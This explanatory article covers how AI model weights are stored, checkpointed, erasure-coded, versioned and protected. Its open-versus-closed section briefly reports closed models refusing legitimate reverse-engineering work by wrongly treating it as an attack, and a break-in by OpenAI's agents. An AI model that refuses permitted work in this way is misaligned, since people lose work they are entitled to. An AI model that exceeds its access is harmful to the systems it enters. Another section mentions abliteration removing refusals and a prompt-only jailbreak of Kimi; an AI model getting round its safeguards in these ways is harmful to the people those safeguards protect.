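# Storing, Versioning and Protecting AI Model Weights

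## What model weights are and how they are stored

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learned in training. A large language model turns the input text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a prediction of the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the predictions. When training stops, the weights stay fixed. The weights and the model's code, which is small by comparison and often public, are enough to run the model.

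Weights are stored on disk as ordinary but very large files. Their owner has to avoid losing them, keep track of versions, get them onto the machines that answer users, and stop other people from copying or changing them. These aims conflict, because every extra copy made to protect against loss can also be stolen.

### Tensors, precision and size

The files store weights in tensors, which are named arrays such as the matrix of one layer. A weight is also called a parameter, and developers give a model's size as its number of parameters. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI lists a vocabulary of 160,000 entries and a hidden dimension of 7,168 for Kimi K3, its model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A table with one row of 7,168 numbers for each entry is therefore a single tensor of more than a billion weights.

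The space a weight takes up depends on its precision, the number of bits that encode it. BF16, a common 16-bit format, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the order of magnitude) and seven for the digits. The 8-bit format E4M3 has only four exponent bits and three bits for the digits, so it covers a much narrower range. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on the software that trains the Olmo models, describes the usual remedy. The software groups the weights into blocks of 32, divides each block by a shared scale factor, rounds the results to 8 bits, and stores the scale factor in one extra byte. Multiplying the rounded values by the scale factor recovers an approximation of the original weights. Converting weights to fewer bits is called quantization, and in this format each weight takes up 33/32 of a byte on average.

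The weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters take up 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter (10¹² × 2 bytes). At 8 bits they take up 1 TB, or 1.03 TB with the scale factors, and at 4 bits about half a terabyte.

Published models come close to this arithmetic. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open family of language models, has 375 billion parameters and 758 GB of final weights, almost exactly 2 bytes per parameter. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba at 56.9 GiB in 16-bit precision and 29.0 GiB in 8-bit. The best public example with a trillion parameters is Moonshot's Kimi K2. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *kimi k2 instruct 0905*, gives an 8-bit storage format, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, put the model at 1.03 TB and its 4-bit successor at 594 GB. Kimi K3 has nearly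 three times as many parameters as K2 but takes only 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Estimating file size therefore now requires knowing the number of bits per parameter as well as the parameter count.

A gigabyte (GB) is 10⁹ bytes and a gibibyte (GiB) is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more, but many tools label one as the other. When Kimi K2 came out, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (Willison, 2025) gave its size as 958.52 GB. If that number is actually in gibibytes, it equals 1.03 TB, so the 958.52 GB and 1.03 TB figures probably describe the same files.

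Kimi K2 is also a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters to process each piece of text. This reduces computation but not storage, because processing the next piece may require any of the others.

### Checkpoints

A model takes far more storage during training than when it is finished. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, the complete state of the run at one moment, so that work can resume after a failure, which is a routine event. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 54-day period in Meta's training of Llama 3 that had 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected.

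Most of a checkpoint is data that the finished model does not need. Training computes with 16-bit weights for speed, but many of its adjustments are too small to register at that precision, so the software also keeps a 32-bit master copy. The usual optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) is Adam, which tracks two running averages for every weight: one of its recent gradients, meaning the direction and size of the suggested changes, and one of their squares. Han and colleagues add it up per parameter:

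- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit master weight
- 4 bytes for the average gradient
- 4 bytes for the average squared gradient

The total is 14 bytes per parameter, so a checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model takes 14 TB, seven times the size of its 16-bit weights. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on making checkpoints smaller, also gives seven as the minimum factor.

Some systems store less. The Olmo software leaves out the 16-bit weights and rebuilds them from the master copy on loading, which reduces the total to 12 bytes per parameter. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* reports a measured checkpoint of 1,863 GiB (2.0 TB) for a mid-sized model of 166.7 billion parameters, within 0.04 GiB of the expected size of three 32-bit arrays. That is six times the size of the model's finished 16-bit weights.

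Training runs also produce many checkpoints. *K2-Horizon* lists 68 for its largest model. Sixty-eight full checkpoints of the trillion-parameter model would take up 952 TB, or 136 TB if they contained only 16-bit weights.

Software divides the weights of large models into shards, files of a few gigabytes that machines can write, send and check in parallel. One example on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models, is *K2 / model-00003-of-00027.safetensors*, a 4.86 GB file that is the third of 27 shards. This K2 is much smaller than Moonshot's trillion-parameter model of the same name, which takes up 2 TB and would need 412 shards of that size. Checkpoints are also sharded because each GPU holds only its own part of the training state and writes only that part. The saved data has to include each tensor's name, shape and numeric type, and the position of each piece within it,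 so that the tensor can be reassembled.

### Block, file and object storage

Block storage is the most basic kind. Like a bare disk, it has numbered blocks of a fixed size, and a computer can read or overwrite any one of them. It is fast, but usually only one machine at a time can use a given volume. File storage adds names and folders, and many machines can share it over a network. Programs can change a few bytes in the middle of a file, so the system has to make sure every machine reads the current contents.

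An object store keeps data as objects, each a sequence of bytes with a little descriptive data, and serves them in response to network requests. Objects live in a bucket, a container with its own access rules. Each object has a key, its full name within the bucket, such as `example-model/v1/model-00003-of-00412.safetensors`. The key is a single string, although its slashes make it look like a folder path, and it is unrelated to encryption keys. A client can upload an object, read all or part of it, replace it or delete it, but generally cannot edit it in place.

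This is not a drawback for finished weights, which engineers write once and serving machines read many times. Engineers store each new version as new objects under new keys. Because existing objects don't change, hundreds of machines can fetch the same shards without coordination. The store can spread the objects over many drives and add parity fragments, extra pieces from which it can rebuild lost data. Each request takes longer to start than a read from a local disk, but the delay hardly matters for shards of several gigabytes.

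Checkpoints suit an object store less well, because a training run writes them in bursts and soon discards most of them. Han and colleagues list three places where they are typically stored: Lustre, a shared file system common in large clusters; Amazon's object store S3; and Ceph, which can act as either. Hugging Face built a separate product for this kind of data because its model repositories run on Git, a version-control tool that keeps a history of every change and is poorly suited to data that programs constantly overwrite. Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets* describes the result as "non-versioned and mutable". In such a bucket, a new upload under an existing key permanently replaces the old object. An object store does not guarantee write-once storage by default, so the owner of the weights has to set and enforce that rule.

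### From the training cluster to the GPU

The trillion-parameter model passes through five places on its way to its users.

1. The training cluster holds the 14 TB of training state in GPU memory, split among many GPUs. To save a checkpoint, each machine first copies its part into its own main memory and then sends it to storage. The system that Han and colleagues built also puts recent checkpoints into the memory of a neighbouring machine, so that training can resume quickly when one machine dies. Copies of the weights therefore exist in several kinds of memory before anything reaches a disk.

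2. The object store receives the checkpoints, at 14 TB each. After the last one, an engineer exports the 16-bit weights and uploads them as 412 shards. Both the 2 TB release and the old checkpoints stay there until somebody deletes them.

3. The model registry is the catalogue that links a model's name and version to its origin, its approval status and its manifest, a small file listing the shards. It normally contains no weights at all. It still needs protection, because whoever can edit it can decide which weights every server loads.

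4. The node cache is a local disk on a serving machine, or node. The node downloads the shards it needs and keeps them, so that a restart does not require another download. Each group of nodes that runs the model has a further 2 TB copy on its disks.

5. GPU memory is the last stop. The weights go from the disk through the node's main memory into the GPUs, where the computation happens. With GPUs of 80 GiB each, 2 TB needs at least 24 of them, before counting any working memory.

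A popular model runs as many replicas. Fifty replicas of a 2 TB model would hold 100 TB of weights in GPU memory and, with full caches, another 100 TB on local disks. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026, *CloakLM*) consider weights more exposed during serving than during training. They argue that training happens in a few tightly managed clusters and keeps changing the weights, whereas serving spreads a fixed set of weights over rented machines in other companies' data centres and leaves it in GPU memory for as long as the service runs. They are proposing a defence for serving, so they have a reason to stress its risks, but the number of copies supports their view. Training also carries its own risk, because a thief who takes a full checkpoint can continue the training run as well as use the model.

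### What needs protecting

Owners want their weights to have secrecy, integrity and availability. Secrecy means only people and machines with permission can read the weights. Integrity means the weights in use are exactly the ones the developer approved, with no accidental or malicious changes. Availability means people can get the weights when they need them. Extra copies improve availability but not secrecy or integrity, which depend mostly on four cryptographic tools.

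A digest is a short fingerprint that a fixed mathematical function computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, the function that Hugging Face uses for the 4.86 GB shard above, always produces a 256-bit digest. Changing a single bit of the shard would produce a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one.

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble data, and it is fast enough for terabytes. The owner then has to keep the key safe, because anyone who steals it can read everything, and losing it means losing the weights too.

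In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. It is slow, so in practice people use it to send a short symmetric key rather than the 2 TB of data.

A signature also relies on a key pair. The holder of the private key computes a short value from a file's digest, and anyone with the public key can check that the value matches the file. A digest alone may not reveal tampering, because an attacker who can replace a shard can often replace the digest listed next to it. But the attacker cannot produce a valid signature for the new shard without the private key.

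### Why a stolen copy is valuable

Stealing weights means copying them. The owner still has everything, may notice nothing, and has no way to get the copy back.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. Jain and colleagues write that a competitor could reuse, adapt or serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost. That is about right for private use but too strong for a service with millions of users, which needs many GPUs whoever owns the weights. Willison relays a report by the software developer Awni Hannun, who ran the 4-bit version of the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking on two desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each, generating about 15 tokens (word fragments) a second. An unnamed source told CNBC that training the model had cost $4.6 million, but CNBC could not verify the figure.

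A stolen copy also runs outside the owner's control. A company that keeps its weights to itself can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts, but those protections aren't part of the weight files. The model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but someone who has them can remove it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the technique, known as abliteration, and counts more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". Safeguards on hosted models also fail. The security company Mindgard got past the restrictions on Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 in a week, using only prompts. But a host can see and respond to such an attack, while the owner of a stolen model can't see or stop attacks on the stolen copy.

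*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports what more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research consider most important in AI security. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets ranked first. Hardware that isolates weights while a GPU uses them ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof module to hold them ranked eighth. The paper discloses that some of its authors have a conflict of interest because they work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers. RAND, the research organisation where several of the others work, has also defined five security levels for protecting weights, based on the strength of the attacker each level should withstand.

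### Open and closed weights

All of this assumes that the owner wants to keep the weights secret, but many owners do not. A closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs on machines that its developer controls or rents, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files for anyone to download, run and modify. That differs from open source, which strictly speaking requires a licence that does not restrict who may use the software. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires large companies that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot first, and Willison notes that Moonshot sticks to the term "open weight".

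Companies disagree about whether it is wise to publish weights, which cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that open weights let more people find and fix vulnerabilities and give defenders models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face needed open models for defense that month, CBS News reports. While it was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents, closed models refused to help with the reverse engineering because their safeguards wrongly classified it as an attack, so the company used open models instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter within days that he thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

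Published weights are no longer secret, so encrypting them would achieve nothing. Their integrity matters at least as much as before, because the files now reach users through platforms, mirrors and re-uploads that the developer does not control. Someone who downloads 412 shards from a stranger's account needs a way to check that the developer's weights have not been altered, especially since some file formats can run code on the user's machine when loaded. A digest can confirm this only if the user gets it from the developer or it carries the developer's signature.

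## How erasure coding keeps stored weights from being lost

Drives fail every day in a large data centre, so an object store has to keep more data than its customers upload. The simplest method is to put full copies on different machines. *Erasure Coding in Windows Azure Storage* (Huang, Simitci and colleagues, 2012) described Microsoft's move from three copies, then the industry standard, to erasure coding, which is cheaper. An erasure code divides data into k fragments and computes m parity fragments for rebuilding lost ones. For the trillion-parameter model, this cuts the disk space from 6 TB to under 3 TB, and the data can survive more failures than with three copies.

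### One parity fragment

The smallest erasure code has a single parity fragment. The store computes it with XOR, an operation on two bits that gives 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Take three data fragments of four bits each, on three drives:

- A = 1011
- B = 0110
- C = 1100

A XOR B is 1101, and 1101 XOR C is 0001. This is the parity fragment P, and it goes on a fourth drive.

Suppose the drive holding B fails. The store XORs the three fragments it still has: 1011 XOR 1100 is 0111, and 0111 XOR 0001 is 0110, which is B. This works because XORing the same value twice cancels it out. P is the XOR of A, B and C, so XORing it with A and C leaves only B.

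The same method works on gigabyte-sized fragments, one bit at a time. But if two drives fail at once, the store can't recover the data because it has only one equation for two unknowns.

### Reed-Solomon codes

Surviving more losses requires more equations. Huang and colleagues illustrate this in their slides with two data values, a = 2 and b = 3, and two parity values, a + b = 5 and 2a + b = 7. Any two of the four numbers are enough to recover a and b. If both data values are lost, subtracting 5 from 7 gives a = 2, and a + b = 5 then gives b = 3.

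A generator matrix writes this down for any number of fragments. It has one row per fragment and one column per data value:

```
1  0               a
0  1     a         b
1  1  ×  b    =    a + b
2  1               2a + b
```

With k data fragments and m parity fragments, the encoding matrix has k + m rows and k columns. Losing a fragment removes its row. If k rows remain, the store has k equations in k unknowns, which it can solve as long as no equation follows from the others. The codes that Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon published in 1960 meet this condition for every choice of k rows.

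Such a matrix can be built from polynomials. Exactly one polynomial of degree below k passes through k given points. The encoder treats the k data values as heights at k positions on the x-axis, finds the polynomial through them, and uses its heights at m other positions as the parity values. Any k of the k + m points determine the same polynomial, because two different polynomials of degree below k can agree at k − 1 positions at most. For k = 2, the polynomial is a straight line, which two points determine.

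In ordinary arithmetic, sums can outgrow a byte and divisions can leave fractions, so Reed-Solomon software usually works in a finite field with 256 elements, one for each value of a byte. Addition in this field is XOR. Multiplication is defined so that every product is a single byte and every element except zero has an inverse, which keeps the equations solvable. In this field, the toy example's parities become 1 and 7 instead of 5 and 7. The encoder computes the first byte of each parity fragment from the first bytes of the data fragments, then moves on to the second byte, so parity fragments are as long as data fragments.

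The top k rows of the matrix copy the data unchanged, which makes the code systematic. Reading is fast because the copied fragments need no decoding, but anyone who obtains one can read that part of the data unless it was encrypted first.

A common choice is 10+4, in which ten data fragments and four parity fragments form a stripe. With 1 GB fragments, the 2 TB model fills 200 stripes, each with 10 GB of weights and 4 GB of parity. The model then takes 2.8 TB of raw disk, and each stripe survives the loss of any four fragments. Three full copies take 6 TB and survive the loss of two. The 68 full training checkpoints in the previous section, 952 TB in all, would take 1.3 PB with 10+4 coding and 2.9 PB as three copies.

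### The yearly risk of losing a stripe

The chance of losing data depends first on how often drives fail. The storage company Backblaze (2026) reports that about 341,000 of its drives had an annualised failure rate of 1.24% in the first quarter of 2026, and 1.39% over their lifetime. The estimate here uses a slightly pessimistic 1.5%. It also assumes that the store replaces a lost fragment within a day and that drives fail independently.

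The chance that a given drive fails on a given day is then p = 0.015 / 365, or about 4.1 × 10⁻⁵. Three copies are lost if all three drives fail on the same day. A 10+4 stripe is lost if at least five of its 14 drives do, and there are 2,002 ways to choose five drives from 14. Over a year:

- three copies: 365 × p³ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹
- 10+4: 365 × 2,002 × p⁵ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁷

In theory, the code is about 300,000 times less likely to lose data than three copies, and it takes less than half the space. Losing any one stripe makes the model incomplete, so for a model with 200 stripes, the probability of loss under either method is up to 200 times higher, but still tiny.

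These figures are also sensitive to their assumptions. The simple calculation misses failures that overlap across midnight. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, by Ford, Labelle and colleagues, gives a more careful formula that counts those failures and assumes that a stripe's missing fragments come back one at a time. With the same inputs, the formula gives 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for three copies and 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ for 10+4. The 10+4 figure is 120 times the simple result. Repair time matters even more. Backblaze allows 156 hours for a repair in its durability calculation. Using that instead of one day multiplies the simple result by about 42 for three copies and nearly 1,800 for 10+4.

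### Why the real risk is higher

The most important assumption, that nodes fail independently, is false. For a year, Ford and colleagues followed tens of Google storage clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 nodes. About 37% of node failures came in bursts, with successive failures no more than two minutes apart. Most large bursts were associated with one rack or a group of racks.

They then modelled how long a stripe would last on average before too many of its fragments were unavailable. With independent failures, a 9+4 code lasted almost seven million times as long as three copies. With the bursts they had observed, it lasted about a third as long as three copies. These figures include stripes that are only temporarily unavailable, so they don't measure permanent loss. But they suggest that the code's huge modelled advantage comes mostly from assuming that failures are independent. Faster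 repair doesn't restore that advantage, since cutting recovery time by 90% reduced unavailability by only 6% for a 6+3 code with the observed bursts.

Drives can also share a defect. In the last quarter of 2025, one of Backblaze's 8 TB models had an annualised failure rate of 10.29%, and all of those drives were in the same part of a data centre. *f4* (Muralidhar, Lloyd and colleagues, 2014) describes a worse case at Facebook. The annual failure rate of a batch of bad disks, in a region that was hotter than usual, rose from about 1% to more than 60% for several weeks. Facebook lost no data, because related blocks were in cooler places. If all 14 drives of a 10+4 stripe had been failing at an annual rate of 60%, the simple formula's result would have been about 100 million times higher than at 1.5%.

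The formula doesn't account for software faults. A faulty encoder could write wrong parity to every stripe even when every drive is healthy. Microsoft's software guards against this by test-decoding each newly coded piece of data in several ways, including with four fragments missing, before it deletes the full copies.

Human error is a bigger problem than hardware failure. Google Cloud names accidental deletion by a user or storage administrator as the most common cause of data loss. DSHR's Blog (2018) illustrates how this limits the benefit of more reliable hardware. If hardware failure causes a third of all losses, making the hardware a thousand times more reliable reduces total losses by only about a third. For an AI company that already uses a decent erasure code, another parity fragment is therefore probably less useful than a control that stops an engineer from accidentally deleting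 a bucket.

### Writing, reading and repairing

In Microsoft's published design, the store keeps three full copies of new data before coding it. When an engineer uploads the 2 TB model, the store appends each shard, block by block, to a large container called an extent, and confirms each write only after three machines have saved the block. When an extent reaches between 1 and 3 GB, the store seals it against further changes. Later, in the background, one of the three machines cuts the extent into data fragments, computes the parity, and sends each fragment to a machine in a different rack. The store deletes the three full copies only after the checks, so the model takes up 6 TB at first and less space once the copies are gone.

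A normal read needs no decoding because the code is systematic. The client looks up which machine holds the fragment it needs and reads the bytes directly.

If that machine is down or overloaded, another one has to reconstruct the missing bytes. In Facebook's f4, it requests the same byte range from the nine other data blocks and the four parity blocks, and decodes the first ten replies. If the client wants only a small part of a block, it rebuilds just that part rather than the whole block, which is typically 1 GB. Decoding takes microseconds, so almost all the delay comes from fetching the other fragments. Huang and colleagues measured this delay on Microsoft's production cluster. Under light load, reading 4 MB directly took 99 milliseconds, while reconstructing it from 12 fragments took 893. The machines had 1-gigabit-per-second network cards, so the times would be far shorter today, but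 the extra traffic is the same.

Repair permanently replaces lost fragments by rebuilding them on other machines. The store waits before starting a repair, because most outages end by themselves. Ford and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of outages lasted longer than 15 minutes, which is how long Google's system typically waited before it started to recover data. The store then repairs the stripes that have lost the most fragments first.

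Repairs take a lot of traffic. Replacing a lost fragment in a 10+4 code requires reading ten other fragments, whereas replacing a lost copy requires reading only one other copy. Rebuilding a full 20 TB drive therefore requires 200 TB of reads. Finishing in a day would take 2.3 GB per second across the cluster, on top of customers' reads. Storage systems therefore limit the speed of repairs, which lengthens the period in which further failures are dangerous. In a Facebook drill, rebuilding 240 TB took three days, and the slowest 1% of reads took 500 milliseconds or more, compared with about 80 normally.

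### Local reconstruction codes

Microsoft wanted to store only 1.33 bytes for each byte of data. An ordinary 12+4 Reed-Solomon code achieves this, but rebuilding a lost fragment requires reading 12 others. Huang and colleagues designed a local reconstruction code to cut that to six.

The 12+2+2 layout splits the 12 data fragments into two groups of six. Each group has a local parity fragment, the XOR of its six members. Two global parity fragments combine all 12 data fragments with different coefficients, as in a Reed-Solomon code. When one data fragment is missing, the store XORs the five others in its group with the local parity. This requires six reads, and the 4 MB reconstruction took 418 milliseconds instead of 893. The store uses the global parities only when a group has lost more than its local parity can repair.

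The saving comes with weaker protection, because a 12+4 Reed-Solomon code survives any four lost fragments, while 12+2+2 survives any three but only some combinations of four. If four data fragments from the same group are lost, they can't be recovered, because only three useful equations remain, one from the group's local parity and two from the global parities. Under the paper's rule for recoverable patterns, the store can repair 1,568 of the 1,820 possible combinations of four lost fragments, or 86%. Microsoft considered this a good trade because losing a single fragment is far more common than losing four at once.

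The groups also help with software updates. Microsoft's machines go offline for updates in batches, and the store never puts two fragments of the same group in one batch. This means that during an update, every data fragment can be read directly or rebuilt from its own group.

Facebook's f4 system uses a plain 10+4 code and puts the 14 blocks on different racks, but they are all in one data centre, so the code alone can't protect against losing the whole centre. Facebook at first kept a second coded copy in another data centre, for a total of 2.8 bytes stored per byte of data. It later replaced the second copy with XOR, storing block A in one data centre, block B in another, and A XOR B in a third. If any one of the centres fails, its block can be rebuilt from the other two. Each of the three blocks takes up 1.4 times its size, and together they hold two blocks' worth of data, so the total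 is 2.1 bytes per byte.

| Scheme | Raw disk for the 2 TB model | Losses each stripe survives | Reads to rebuild one data fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 6 TB | any 2 | 1 |
| 10+4 | 2.8 TB | any 4 | 10 |
| 12+4 | 2.67 TB | any 4 | 12 |
| 12+2+2 (Azure) | 2.67 TB | any 3, and 86% of fours | 6 |
| 10+4 with XOR across data centres (f4) | 4.2 TB | any 4, or a whole data centre | 10 |

### What providers disclose

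The Microsoft and Facebook papers are more than ten years old, and the companies may now use different systems. Some smaller providers publish their current layout. Akamai's *Data durability* uses an 8+4 configuration as its example, describes how the system distributes the parts over disks, servers and racks, and explains what its durability figure leaves out. Backblaze's *Resiliency, Durability, and Availability* describes dividing each file among 20 servers. In a talk for Backblaze, Patterson (2022) said the code was 17+3 on drives smaller than 16 TB and 16+4 on larger ones.

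Most customers see durability only as a number of nines. Backblaze's *What's the Diff* lists eleven nines (99.999999999% a year) for Amazon S3 and Google Cloud, and twelve to sixteen for some Azure services. Taken at face value, eleven nines would mean losing one of the model's 412 shards about every 240 million years. Backblaze also says it is the only provider to disclose its calculation, though it has a commercial interest in making that claim.

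The result of that calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. In the 2018 version, Backblaze expects 0.00146 drive failures in each 156-hour repair window, calculates the chance of four failures in one window, and repeats this for the 56 windows in a year. If the calculation covers the 20 drives that share a file, it assumes that 0.41% of drives fail each year. With the 1.39% that the company now reports, the same formula gives eight nines instead of eleven. The fourth parity fragment used on larger drives brings the result back to eleven nines if repairs take no longer than before. Backblaze is right to argue that the exact number of nines doesn't matter at this level, because the formula ignores many other causes of loss.

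### Why coding does not keep weights secret

Erasure coding spreads a model over many drives but does not keep it secret. In a systematic code, the data fragments are readable pieces of the original, so a thief who takes one drive with a 1 GB data fragment of the example model has half a billion of its weights. That isn't a working model, but anyone who can read ten fragments from each stripe can recover all of it, and a person with ordinary access to the object store can read the model without collecting fragments. Secrecy requires encrypting the data before coding it, as f4 does.

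Secret sharing resembles erasure coding but also provides secrecy. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme also uses a polynomial of degree below k, and any k shares recover the data. But the secret is only the polynomial's constant term, which is its value at zero. The other coefficients are random, and no one receives the value at zero as a share.

A small example with k = 2 uses arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around after 10. To share the secret 5, the owner picks a random slope, say 3, and hands out points on the line 5 + 3x. The share at x = 1 is 8, and the share at x = 2 is 11, which wraps to 0. Someone with both shares can compute the slope and recover the 5. Someone with only the 8 learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope produces an 8 at x = 1.

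This protection takes a lot of storage, since each share is as large as the secret. Fourteen shares of the 2 TB model would take 28 TB, ten times as much as the 14 fragments in a 10+4 code. Fourteen shares of a 32-byte encryption key take only 448 bytes. It therefore makes sense to split the key into shares and erasure-code the encrypted weights.

### Checksums and deliberate changes

The decoding described so far requires knowing which fragments are missing. But a drive can return wrong data without reporting an error, and decoding with a wrong fragment gives a wrong result. Stores therefore keep a checksum, a short value computed from the data, with each block. Azure's software checks it on every read. If the data doesn't match the checksum, the store treats the block as missing, reconstructs it from other fragments, and schedules a replacement.

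Blocks that nobody reads could go bad unnoticed, so background programs regularly reread old data and compare it with its checksums, a process called scrubbing. Ford and colleagues report that scrubbing at Google found mismatches in one in a million to one in ten million older data blocks, mostly on a few disks.

These checksums detect accidental corruption but don't protect against deliberate changes. Azure uses a cyclic redundancy check, which is fast and reliably detects random errors, but anyone who changes a block can easily compute a matching checksum. An attacker with permission to write to the store doesn't need to, because the store does it for them. If they upload an altered shard under an existing name, the store computes new checksums and parity for it, spreads the fragments over 14 racks, and later repairs the altered shard just as it would the original. The original is recoverable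 only if the store keeps earlier versions, and only a digest or signature from outside the store can reveal the change.

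## How versions of a model are named, kept and deleted

An object store keeps whatever bytes someone last uploaded under a name, so a team that publishes models has to manage the names itself. Suppose the owner of the trillion-parameter model has trained version 2 while fifty replicas still serve version 1. If a node restarts while the 412 new shards are uploading, it must load either all of version 1 or all of version 2.

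### Publishing a version

A safe procedure runs in this order:

1. The machine that exports the weights computes a SHA-256 digest of each shard as it writes the file.
2. It uploads the shards under keys that nobody has used before. Version 1 stays untouched.
3. A second program reads the shards back from the store and compares their digests with the first set. If a shard doesn't match, the exporting machine uploads it again.
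4. Once all 412 match, the program writes the manifest.
5. The team registers the version. The entry in the model registry holds the name, the version number, the manifest's digest, the training run that produced the weights, and the approval status.
6. After testing and approval, someone moves the label "production" in the registry from version 1 to version 2.

The manifest is a text file of about 50 KB with one line per shard:

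```
key                                                   bytes       sha256
example-model/v2/model-00001-of-00412.safetensors     4860000000  9f2c41...
example-model/v2/model-00002-of-00412.safetensors     4860000000  07be93...
```

A node goes through the chain in the opposite direction. It looks up the label, gets the manifest's digest from the registry, and fetches the manifest and then the shards. Publishing in the order above ensures that everything exists before anything points to it. If the upload breaks off after 300 shards, the store holds 1.46 TB of files that no manifest lists and no node will fetch. Storing them costs money until a clean-up job removes them. That job has to leave recent files alone because files from an upload in progress look the same as files from an abandoned one.

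Writing the manifest first would cause nodes to try to fetch shards that aren't there yet. Overwriting version 1's files would be worse, because a node that started during the overwrite could fetch 200 new shards and 212 old ones. Both versions have tensors with the same names and shapes, so software that doesn't check digests would load the mixture without an error, and the model would give bad answers.

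Hugging Face's storage system, Xet, enforces the same order. It packs pieces of files into containers called xorbs, and Hugging Face's *Upload Protocol* requires a client to upload every xorb before the metadata file that refers to it. (Confusingly, Xet's name for that metadata file is "shard".)

### Labels and digests

A label is convenient for people but unreliable for servers. If fifty replicas each load "production" when they start, and one restarts after the label has moved from version 1 to version 2, that replica runs version 2 while the other 49 still run version 1. This accidental mix gives users different answers depending on which machine they reach.

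A deployment should therefore look up the label once and record the manifest's digest in its own configuration. That 32-byte value identifies the exact contents of all 2 TB, because changing one bit of a shard changes the shard's digest, which changes the manifest and therefore the manifest's digest. A node that checks the manifest against the recorded digest, and each shard against the manifest, can't load anything else by accident. A signature on the manifest can also prove who published it. A name doesn't guarantee the contents or the publisher, since on a public platform somebody else may be able to take over a name that its first owner has given up.

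A deployment that pins a model by its digest no longer picks up fixes automatically. Somebody has to change the digest in the configuration for each new release, but these changes also leave a reviewable record of which weights ran when.

### What a rollback needs

If version 2 is faulty, the team points the deployment back to version 1's digest. Updating the registry takes seconds, but loading the weights takes longer because fifty replicas have to fetch 100 TB in total, unless their local disks still hold the old shards.

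Restoring a model's old behaviour requires the matching tokenizer as well as the old weights. The tokenizer splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number, which selects a row in the model's vocabulary table. If version 2 came with a renumbered vocabulary, using it with version 1's weights would select the wrong rows. No error would appear, because the numbers would still point to rows that exist.

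The configuration file gives the number of layers, their dimensions and various constants. A wrong dimension usually stops the model from loading, but a wrong constant in the formula that encodes word positions doesn't change any tensor's shape, so the model loads and performs worse. The model's output also depends on the serving code, including the template that arranges a conversation into the text format used in training. All these files are tiny next to the weights, so listing them in the same manifest with their own digests adds almost no overhead. For the code, the manifest can hold the digest of the packaged software.

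### Versioning and locks in the object store

An engineer or a faulty script can break the convention of using new keys for each release. Object stores offer another safeguard. When the owner of an Amazon S3 bucket turns on versioning, an upload under an existing key adds a new version and keeps the previous one as "noncurrent", according to Amazon's guide *How S3 Versioning works*. A read returns the newest version unless it specifies the ID of an older one.

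AWS's *Working with delete markers* explains that when a delete request gives no version ID, S3 keeps the object's data and adds a delete marker, an empty placeholder that becomes the current version. Reads then return a "404 Not Found" error and ordinary listings leave the object out, but removing the marker brings it back. To erase data permanently, a user has to name the version ID in the delete request.

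Lifecycle rules automate deletion. In a versioned bucket, the Expiration rule only adds a delete marker to the current version, and a separate rule, NoncurrentVersionExpiration, permanently removes the old data. If a team sets only Expiration, the bucket will look empty but the team will keep paying for the data in it. AWS charges the normal rate for noncurrent versions, according to its *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket*.

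Versioning doesn't stop a person with enough rights from deleting every version by ID. For that, S3 has Object Lock, which makes an object version write-once for a fixed period or until someone lifts a legal hold. AWS's *Configuring S3 Object Lock* lists versioning as a precondition. The lock has two modes:

- In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete a locked version. Their request has to include an explicit override, but AWS notes that its web console includes it by default, so a privileged user who clicks "delete" succeeds.
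- In compliance mode, nobody can delete the version or shorten its retention period, AWS states, and that includes the account's root user.

Compliance mode protects well against a stolen administrator password or a careless script, but it is a bad choice for weights that the owner may have to withdraw, for example because the training data included material the owner had no right to use. Neither mode prevents a new upload under the same key from becoming the current version, and a node that requests the key without a version ID gets the new bytes. The lock guarantees that the original is kept, and checking the digest in the manifest stops the node from loading the replacement.

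### The cost of keeping fifty versions

Fifty versions of the 2 TB model take up 100 TB, or 140 TB of raw disk with a 10+4 erasure code. *ZipLLM* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to shrink large collections of models, estimates that storing 8.5 PB on S3 costs more than $2.2 million a year. That is about $260 per terabyte, so each version costs roughly $520 a year and all fifty cost about $26,000. Fifty full training checkpoints of 14 TB each would cost about $180,000 a year.

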